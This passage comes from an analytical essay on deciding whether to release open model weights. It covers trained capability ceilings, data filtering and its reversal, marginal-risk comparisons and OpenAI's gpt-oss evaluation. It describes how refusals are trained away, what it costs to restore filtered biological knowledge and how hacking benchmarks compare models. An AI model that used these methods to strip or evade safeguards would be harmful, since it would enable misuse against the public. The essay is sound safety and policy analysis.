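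A release decision doesn't require answering that question. It requires a forecast of what will happen if the weights are released, and the original developer is the last party who can stop the download. A person can hold the trainer fully to blame for an attack and still think the developer should have foreseen it. The objection is stronger where the trainer could have used someone else's weights just as easily, because withholding the model would then prevent very little.

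The rule may also block useful tools that few people would convert into weapons. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues accept that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but they remain concerned about highly motivated users. Even a small share of users can be dangerous when a model is widely downloaded. If one in 100,000 of GLM-5.3's roughly 410,000 monthly downloads went to someone able and willing to build a weapon from it, that would be about four downloads a month. The number of people would be smaller, because many downloads are automatic or repeated.

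Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This leaves fewer possible attackers, though they are the most capable ones.

The rule has no term for the benefits of release. A model with a total of 61 fails whether it would help ten hospitals or ten thousand. Casper and colleagues warn that keeping some models closed might hold back open science or concentrate power. A decision-maker can allow for this when setting T by asking at what level the likely harm would outweigh the good that an open release normally does. The answer will be more convincing for an ability that could kill thousands of people than for one that helps with petty fraud, where a fixed ceiling that ignores both benefits and likelihood is hard to defend.

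### Whether resistant safeguards can lower the ceiling

If a model fails, its developer can try to make it harder to train. Under rule one, this safeguard counts only if it lowers the measured ceiling. If an attacker with budget b must use r of it to undo the safeguard, only b − r is left for adding skill, so the protected model's ceiling is roughly C(b − r).

Suppose an unprotected model reaches 62 with $100,000, and each doubling of the budget adds 3 points. If the threshold is 60 and the margin is 5, a safeguard has to bring the ceiling below 55. The unprotected model reaches 55 with about $20,000, so undoing the safeguard has to cost the attacker more than about $80,000 of the $100,000. A safeguard that costs $1,000 to undo would lower the ceiling by less than a tenth of a point.

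Casper and colleagues' review of attacks showed that defences added after the initial training fall far short of this. Filtering the pretraining data does better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological threats. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added later.

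Restoring the missing knowledge took up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would now cost about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text.

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences as a language model learns from text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size, while performance on other proteins barely changed. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20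 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. The 3-billion-parameter model needed three to six times as much computation as the 650-million-parameter one, but the cost was still trivial for a professional team.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to make unwanted knowledge harder to train back into a model than filtering alone does. They started with filtered data and interrupted the normal training with steps in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical writing as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

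The experiment's cost can be roughly scaled to Beam, a current model that the company Reflection introduced in November 2026. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. Training computation depends mainly on the parameters in use, so each token would cost about 3.4 times as much as in the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment. The $50 run would then cost about $170, or $3,400 with twenty times as many tokens. This estimate leaves out the overhead of handling such a large model, and a larger model may need a different amount of text, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 20 to reach the $80,000 in the example.

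The evidence on model size is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning data relative to their pretraining compute. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model of Beam's size.

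The measured resistance may also depend on the attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear after an adjustment that took little compute and left the model's behaviour unchanged.

An attacker can avoid retraining a filtered model by giving it the missing information directly. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a text containing the answer. An agent that searches the web may find such texts by itself. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than novices, so a model ignorant of the field may also search badly, but they knew of no direct test in large models. An evaluator should therefore test a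 filtered model with its search tools before concluding that filtering lowered its ceiling.

It isn't clear what training data a developer would filter out to keep a model from learning to hack. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has suggested that offensive cyber skill may be emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer would have to remove much of what makes the model useful. Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to filter. Thinking Machines argues that a meaningful share of it consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from specific documents, but concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the filter removed.

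Developers might instead separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the network. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies ways to control access to such abilities in a language model. A developer could then withhold the module with the dangerous ability, publish the rest, and offer the complete model only to vetted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown this only at small scale. The evaluator would still have to train the published part to find out how easily the missing ability could be restored.

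A claim of data filtering also needs to be checked before it is given any weight. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering among its safety measures, but the steps it describes remove duplicates, personal data and sexual content. Reflection leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. The current filtering may be worthwhile, but it gives no reason to expect a lower ceiling for biological or cyber attacks.

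On present evidence, filtering the training data is unlikely to change the result for a model that fails against a professional team with $100,000. It could change the result against an attacker with a few hundred dollars, as long as nobody has published a version with the knowledge restored. Filtering could also help if the text needed to restore the knowledge is hard to obtain, since the $50 estimate assumes that the attacker already has it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle obtaining the text would be. A developer who relies on this obstacle should show that the removed material is scarce, which will be difficult if the filter removed published scientific papers.

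## Comparing the trained ceiling with open agents that already exist

If attackers can already download a model that is just as capable, withholding a new one does little to stop them. Under rule two, a developer may therefore publish the weights if the trained ceiling C exceeds the comparator's score E by no more than the allowance a (C − E ≤ a). The rule does not limit how high the two scores may be.

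### Where the test comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. In a summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called an MIT study of this danger a cautionary tale because it lacked such a comparison.

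Their framework has six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
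6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without expertise make such pictures, victims had already suffered, and the available defences were weak.

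In reaching their verdict on software flaws, the researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. At the time, they also knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. An evaluator can't apply that verdict to agents that build working attacks on their own, and has to repeat the six steps for those agents.

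Kapoor and colleagues said that their framework was too incomplete to decide a release, because it neither weighs benefits against risks nor considers what would be lost by withholding a model. Rule two turns the framework into a decision rule by adding an allowance, the largest lead the new model may have over a comparison model. The evaluator chooses a comparison model that the assumed attacker could obtain, then gives both models the same training and the same test. The developer sets the allowance before seeing either result, and publishes the weights only if the new model's lead is within it.

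### Treating both models alike

The first example of rule two gave the comparator a single score of 40. In practice a comparator has a shipped score and a trained ceiling, just as the new model does. Suppose the best open agent scores 35 as shipped and 45 after the same training that took the invented model from 15 to 44. There are then four possible comparisons:

| | Comparator as shipped (35) | Comparator after training (45) |
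|---|---|---|
| New model as shipped (15) | 20 points behind | 30 points behind |
| New model after training (44) | 9 points ahead | 1 point behind |

With an allowance of 5, the new model fails only if the evaluator trains it and leaves the comparator alone. The evaluator then attributes to the new weights 10 points that an attacker could have gained by training the old ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI made this kind of comparison, testing a trained gpt-oss against DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as released. This mistake can only make the new model look more dangerous relative to the old one, so it at least errs on the side of caution. Testing the new model as released is a more serious mistake, because almost any model with good refusal training would pass.

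Equal treatment means giving both models the same computing power, practice tasks, tools and number of attempts. Even then, a training method the developer has refined on its own model may work poorly on the comparator. The evaluator should try more than one method on each model and keep the best result for each. If someone has already published a stronger fine-tuned version of the comparator, that version's score is the minimum for E.

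A developer that wants to publish its model benefits from a low C and a high E. It could train the comparator more carefully than its own model, and both runs would still look honest in the record. This is a good reason to have an outside evaluator train both.

### Setting the allowance

The allowance should measure added harm rather than percentage growth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. On a test, going from 5% to 10% doubles the success rate, while going from 45% to 50% raises it by a ninth. Both add five successful attacks per hundred attempts, so C − E is five percentage points in both cases. Someone still has to judge how much harm five more successes would do, which depends on whether the tasks resemble school puzzles or attacks on a browser that billions of people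 use.

The allowance must also exceed the error in the comparison. Both scores come from a limited number of tasks, so each has a standard error, and the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If each model attempts its own set of 200 tasks and scores about 45%, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points and the difference has one of 5.0 points. The invented model's measured lead of −1 would then be consistent with a true lead of 7 points, which is over the allowance.

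Giving both models the same 200 tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. If the models get different results on only a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the difference falls to about 3.2 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the lead is then −1 + 1.645 × 3.2, or about 4, so the model passes even when judged by that limit.

Some errors cancel in a comparison, which is part of the appeal of marginal risk. A training method that draws too little out of both models lowers C and E together. Under rule one, that error would go unnoticed. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue more generally that a difference in risk is usually easier to measure than the total. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute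 probability.

### Open models, closed models or a search engine

The choice of comparator can matter more than any of these refinements. In early July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2, the best open model, a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2. If we ignore further training, a new model that scored 44 at that time would have led GLM-5.2 by about 23 points and GPT-5.5 by about 3, and trailed Mythos Preview by about 13. With an allowance of 5 points, its developer would have had to withhold the weights if the comparator was GLM-5.2, but could have released them if it was GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview.

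CAISI measured the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. Its scores show what the models can do, which may be far more than an attacker could get from them. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

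Scoring a closed model at zero would be just as wrong. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safe, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. The fair comparison is with the closed model with its safeguards on, tested by someone who spends the assumed attacker's budget trying to bypass them. Few evaluators have published results from such a test, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones.

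A closed model is also a less lasting source of help for misuse. If a developer publishes open weights because a hosted rival is easy to misuse, and the rival fixes the problem a month later, people can still misuse the open copies.

Tse and colleagues decide how much scrutiny a release needs by comparing the model with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing, one at the same level gets a standard evaluation, and one well below gets lighter measures. This works for sorting a large number of models, but it could let the most capable open model through with little scrutiny if closed models were far enough ahead.

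The oldest and most demanding comparison is with a person using a search engine. It shows everything AI adds, including what earlier models contributed. The usual method is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. This works better for dangers that depend on knowledge, such as biological weapons, than for a hacking agent that works alone, where the alternative might be to hire an expert. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a comparison with other language models can be valuable but recommends against making it the only one.

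For rule two, the best open model is the right one to compare against, because an attacker can get it today, remove its refusals and keep it. If the developer also reports a comparison with a search engine, readers can see how far open models as a group have moved beyond that baseline.

### Where the open baseline stood in the summer of 2026

Government institutes published three assessments of open models' hacking ability within a few weeks of each other. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with closed models that perform about as well, and measures how much older the closed models are.

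AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A technical person without security training could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 needed an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

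AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. From both results, AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

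Defenders can use a lag in months to see how long they have before an ability becomes available without safeguards. The lag is less useful for setting an allowance, since models can improve slightly or a great deal in four months. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Besides ExploitBench, it used difficult hacking puzzles, of which GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Opus 4.8 solved 48% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI then combined results from several tests on one scale, using a statistical model in which an AI model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It estimated θ and δ from which tasks each AI model solved and failed. On that scale, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus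 4.6. This method lets evaluators compare models that took partly different tests, which is useful when the developer of the comparison model has published little.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together, shortly before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it ahead of GLM-5.2 on both main tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a complete run shows that the model could attack a small, poorly defended company once someone had given it a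 way in.

Kimi K3's lead on ExploitBench was 8 points, which is more than an allowance of 5. An evaluator who took GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 from CAISI's earlier assessment would have calculated a lead of nearly 11. GLM-5.2 got different scores with the same weights, which is a good reason to test both models again in one set-up rather than copy the comparator's score from an old report.

None of these assessments included further training. UK AISI and CAISI describe no fine-tuning of Kimi K3. AISI writes that it made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities and so probably underestimated them slightly. The underestimate may be slight for an attacker who only improves the prompts, but it looks larger for one with a developer's resources, because Z.ai's next model gained 30 points on ExploitBench from the same base. The three assessments therefore fill only the left-hand column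 of the table above, which covers the comparator as shipped, and rule two requires the right-hand column.

They also went out of date quickly. According to Z.ai's figures, the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August raised the best open score on ExploitBench from 32.2 to 54.4. A new model scoring 44 would have led the best open model by about 12 points in mid-August and trailed it by about 10 at the start of September. A developer applying rule two should repeat the comparison just before release and record the date and the exact version it compared against.

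### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open agent reaches 45 after training and every developer uses an allowance of 5. One developer publishes a model with a ceiling of 50, a second then publishes one at 55, and a third publishes one at 60. Each model passes because it exceeds the previous best by exactly 5. After n such releases the baseline is E₀ + na, here 45 + 3 × 5 = 60, which is the threshold at which rule one blocked a release in its worked example.

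The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this compounding, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says it could lead people to inadvertently release an unacceptably dangerous technology. This can happen even if no one in the sequence cheats or makes a mistake.

A developer can also produce the sequence alone. If its new model leads by 15 points, it can publish three versions a few weeks apart, each 5 points better than the last. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the general criticism that a developer can keep the marginal risk of every step small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. One answer is to bar developers from comparing a new model with their own earlier ones, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls such comparisons between successive open releases a slippery slope. But two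 companies could get the same result by taking turns releasing models, and neither would break that rule.

The post adds that more developers make the rise faster, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total goes up by 10%. For test scores, this is true only if each company measures against the previous company's release. If all ten publish on the same day against the same baseline, the best open score rises by only 1%.

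### Three repairs

Each repair adds a second condition to rule two. The table applies the repairs to the same three releases. The cap uses the threshold of 60 and margin of 5 from the last section, and the shared allowance is 8 points a year across all developers.

| Condition | Ceiling 50 | Ceiling 55 | Ceiling 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule two alone, allowance 5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| With an absolute cap | Passes, 50 + 5 is below 60 | Fails, 55 + 5 reaches 60 | Fails |
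| With a baseline frozen at 45 | Passes, lead of 5 | Fails, lead of 10 | Fails |
| With a shared allowance of 8 | Passes, 3 points left | Fails, needs 5 | Fails |

An *absolute cap* applies rule one as an upper limit. It is certain to stop the drift, but it requires the threshold that many developers turn to rule two to avoid. It also faces the objection that rule two starts from, which is that holding back a model at 62 may protect nobody once somebody has published another at 65.

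A *frozen baseline* measures every new model against the best one available on a fixed date. Since E₀ no longer changes, C − E₀ ≤ a is the same as C ≤ E₀ + a, which in the example is a cap of 50. Unlike with an absolute cap, nobody has decided that 50 is safe. The number depends on what was available on the chosen date.

That date greatly affects how large the allowance must be. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of roughly 2023 technology with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and reports that developers are inconsistent in saying which they use. With the older baseline, an allowance of 5 points would block nearly every capable agent, so the allowance would have to be much larger and would become a judgement about how much total risk from AI is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says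 that a fixed standard is consistent but could hold back developers who keep to it while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Moving the date forward every year would ease that problem, but it would also bring back the drift in yearly steps.

A *shared allowance* lets developers as a group raise the baseline by a set amount in a given period. Splitting one large step into three small ones then gains nothing, because all three count against the same allowance. *marginal risk is bs* mentions a related idea, a permitted rate of increase, but says its author had seen nobody propose one. Either scheme would need a body to track the total, with access to comparable measurements of every model. The first developer to publish would use up most of the year's allowance, which rewards haste. Some developers also won't take part. Counting their releases would let a careless company use up what careful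 ones had left unused, while excluding them would leave the total increase without a limit.

A permitted rate also slows the baseline's rise without stopping it. At 1 point a month, a baseline of 45 still reaches 60, but after 15 months instead of three releases. The delay helps only if defenders use it, for instance to fix the kinds of flaw that the current models can find.

### What withholding a model would prevent

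The case for rule two is strongest when the new model adds nothing. Suppose its trained ceiling is 44 and the comparator scores 45. If the developer withholds the model, an attacker uses the comparator and does slightly better. Everyone else is certain to lose the benefits of an open download, and it is hard to name an attack that withholding the model would have stopped.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues from similar premises that regulators should permit powerful open models by default. They would restrict a model only if its risk were unacceptable and no less burdensome measure could reduce it, and they would have to weigh proven risks against benefits. The article also objects that an open developer whose model crosses a fixed threshold near the frontier may suddenly face liability with no clear way to comply. Regulators of other technologies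 do sometimes compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues cite a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art.

But an equal score doesn't always mean that the new model adds nothing. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that have to hold for misuse, and doubt that all of them do:

- Attackers know about the existing model and what it can do. They may instead be familiar with a more famous company's products.
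- They can switch to it easily. A model that needs a rack of expensive processors is a poor substitute for one that runs on a single machine.
- The two models are no more useful together than apart. One might be better at finding flaws and the other at exploiting them.

Price is part of the second condition. AISI estimated that one full run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weaker model, but if a new model matched GLM-5.2's score at V4-Pro's price, an attacker could make nearly forty attempts for the price of one GLM-5.2 run. The evaluator should therefore compare the new model with existing ones at equal spending as well as at an equal number of attempts. Accidents are different, because a model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice does more harm as more people use it, even if another model is just as bad.

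The main objection to rule two concerns who sets the baseline. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations describe OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss as resting on a moving target, with no outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. The next developer could then include those models in its baseline. Williams and colleagues conclude that the least responsible company can set the standard for the industry. Several large developers' policies already allow them to take competitors' models into account. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this could become self-reinforcing if companies also count models they expect from rivals, with each behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

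The comparison also raises a problem of responsibility. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine, but some courts would still hold all five liable. A reply to *marginal risk is bs* gives a similar example with numbers. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of having made it unsafe. The chance of disaster is about 89%. With two developers it would be 86%, so each of the three can claim to add only 3 percentage points.

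The charge and the defence conflict less than they seem to, because the defence justifies only an allowance of zero. Releasing a model whose ceiling is no higher than the comparator's doesn't raise the baseline, however many developers do it. The baseline climbs from 45 to 60 only because each release may add 5 points, and "attackers already have this" doesn't justify those points. A developer who wants a positive allowance has to justify it by the benefits of the more capable model.

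With an allowance of zero, two sources of drift remain. Measurement error lets through some models that are really ahead, which is a reason to apply the rule to the upper end of the interval. Some developers also publish without making any comparison, and rule two can't restrain them but lets everyone else follow. How much harm the followers do depends on price, ease of use and how well the models work together, and C − E measures none of these.

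## How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it applied versions of rules one and two. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They then checked whether the trained model reached OpenAI's threshold, and whether it was much more capable in those fields than the open models people could already download.

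OpenAI's method is still worth studying, but its conclusion about gpt-oss doesn't apply to the open models of 2026, because capabilities have risen since then. In 2025 OpenAI judged its best released models to be well below "High" capability in cybersecurity, one of the levels in its Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's Astra model reached "Critical", the level above "High".

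### Two questions and an assumed attacker

In the model card, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, which is the question behind rule one. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which is the question behind rule two. It did not ask this about cybersecurity, where it compared the fine-tuned model only with its own o3.

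*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attacker OpenAI had in mind. This attacker understands machine learning, has a good system for reinforcement learning, can collect training data in the dangerous field, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

"Seven figures" means $1 million to just under $10 million. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on H100 processors to train gpt-oss-120b. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025) that this much computing costs $4.2 million to $8.4 million. An attacker with close to $10 million could therefore afford the computing for a model like gpt-oss, and would lack only the data and the expertise. An attacker with $1 million could pay for between an eighth and a quarter of the original run. The paper does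 not state how much computing OpenAI's own malicious fine-tuning used, and the model card leaves cost estimates for later, so a reader can't tell what budget the measured ceiling corresponds to.

The researchers further trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its general abilities. For biology, the model also practised answering relevant questions and troubleshooting laboratory work, using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking puzzles with a browser and a terminal for running security tools. The researchers blocked websites that carried solutions to the puzzles, and they saw no cheating.

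OpenAI also scored a version of gpt-oss that had its refusals removed but no further training in either field. The model therefore has a shipped score, a score without refusals (R) and a trained ceiling.

The open models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could do after getting past a closed model's safeguards.

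### Biology

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more.

| Test | What the model has to do | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Trained gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Below | Within error of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
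| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | Below | Clearly above all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Answer questions on pathogens, laboratory methods and virology | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

On the Gryphon test, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the roughly 20% that the researchers estimated an expert would get.

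Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Neither needs a seven-figure budget, since removing refusals is cheap and gpt-oss could already use a browser at release. Someone with far less money than the assumed attacker could probably have achieved much of the measured capability.

Training helped less with laboratory troubleshooting. The researchers added practice material aimed at this weakness, but the model stayed below the expert score of 54% on ProtocolQA. Asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

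The trained model was about level with o3 on SecureBio's automated tests. SecureBio also gave it design tasks and probed it by hand, and according to the model card, it remained below o3 in reliability and depth on the assessment as a whole. The model card also reports that the software DeepSeek R1-0528 used to browse introduced some uncertainty, which matters when the lead is only 3 to 5 points.

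OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the model's initial training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. To see whether the halving had lowered the model's ability, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. They removed the refusals from both models and found no clear difference in biology ability. They took this as a sign that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. But they did not try such training, and elsewhere in the paper they say that restoring the filtered documents could raise the model's maximum ability further.

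### Cybersecurity

The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to the model card, the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The researchers also used five simulated networks, in which a model had to plan and carry out a multi-step attack by itself. Every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI's paper implies that hints led to some successes, but its model card states that no model solved any of the five even with hints.

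Every model scored zero because none could finish the test. This was good evidence that they were far from High, but it doesn't show whether training brought gpt-oss closer to finishing, since a model that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first. A test that counted completed steps, as AISI's later network exercise does, could have detected such progress.

The researchers also tried to raise the puzzle score by training gpt-oss on successful attempts by an early version of o3, and by having it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four points.

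The researchers also estimated how much repeated attempts would raise the chance of success. Their formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If p is 10%, at least one of twelve attempts succeeds 72% of the time when the attempts are independent (α = 1), but only 31% of the time when α is 0.5. They fitted the formula to gpt-oss's results and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

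### Why the cyber gain was small

Removing refusals and letting the model browse both helped in biology but made little difference on the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks. Even after training, the model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints or abandoned good approaches too early, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive agentic training before release, so the researchers were not surprised that further training on hacking puzzles added little.

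This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss had reached its limit. If poor time management and careless tool use were holding the model back, an attacker would want to train it on long tasks of many kinds, but OpenAI's cyber experiment used a few hundred puzzles. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was also a working agent at release, yet broader training of the same base model soon more than doubled the ExploitBench score. A developer that cites earlier agentic training as a reason to expect a small gap should say which tasks the training covered and whether scores were still rising when it stopped.

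The gpt-oss result is even weaker evidence about a model that has had no such training. Golubev and colleagues' Qwen model and the coding model in the SWE-Master experiment both began as poor agents and improved greatly with training. The developer of a conversational model or a base model therefore can't rely on OpenAI's finding of a small gap and has to run the training.

### How the results fit the two rules

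Anyone who tries to put the gpt-oss decision into the formulas for the two rules will find that some of the numbers are missing.

| Quantity | What OpenAI used | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ceiling C | Scores after malicious fine-tuning | The amount of computing spent |
| Safety margin m | No stated figure | How much untried methods might add |
| Threshold T | High capability | Which test scores count as High |
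| Comparator E | Three open models as released | What they could do after the same training |
| Allowance a | No "significant" advance | How many points would be significant |

For rule one, o3 stood in for the missing threshold. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if gpt-oss was no better than o3 after further training, it should be below High too. This worked well in cybersecurity, because o3 was far below the threshold and the trained model did not match o3.

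In biology, the margin below the High threshold was much smaller. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High, and METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so ProtocolQA was especially important for judging whether a model was High. It has only 108 questions, so chance alone can move a score near 40% by about 9 points in either direction. The comparison with o3 is also uncertain. In the paper, the trained model scores one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but in the model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss, o3 scores higher.

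The answer to the second question depends on which version of gpt-oss is used. The model card's introduction states that existing open models nearly matched the *trained* gpt-oss on most tests. The paper states something similar about the *released* gpt-oss without browsing, but describes the trained version as generally the most capable open model. Rule two requires the trained version, which led DeepSeek R1-0528 by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. That lead would pass with an allowance of 5 points and fail with an allowance of zero.

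OpenAI also changed the models it compared gpt-oss with during the evaluation. It started mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. It cited the strength of these two models as the reason that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Updating the comparison was correct, but it made the same weights easier to release than they would have been a few weeks earlier. SecureBio had already finished its tests when OpenAI added the two models, so neither has a score on them.

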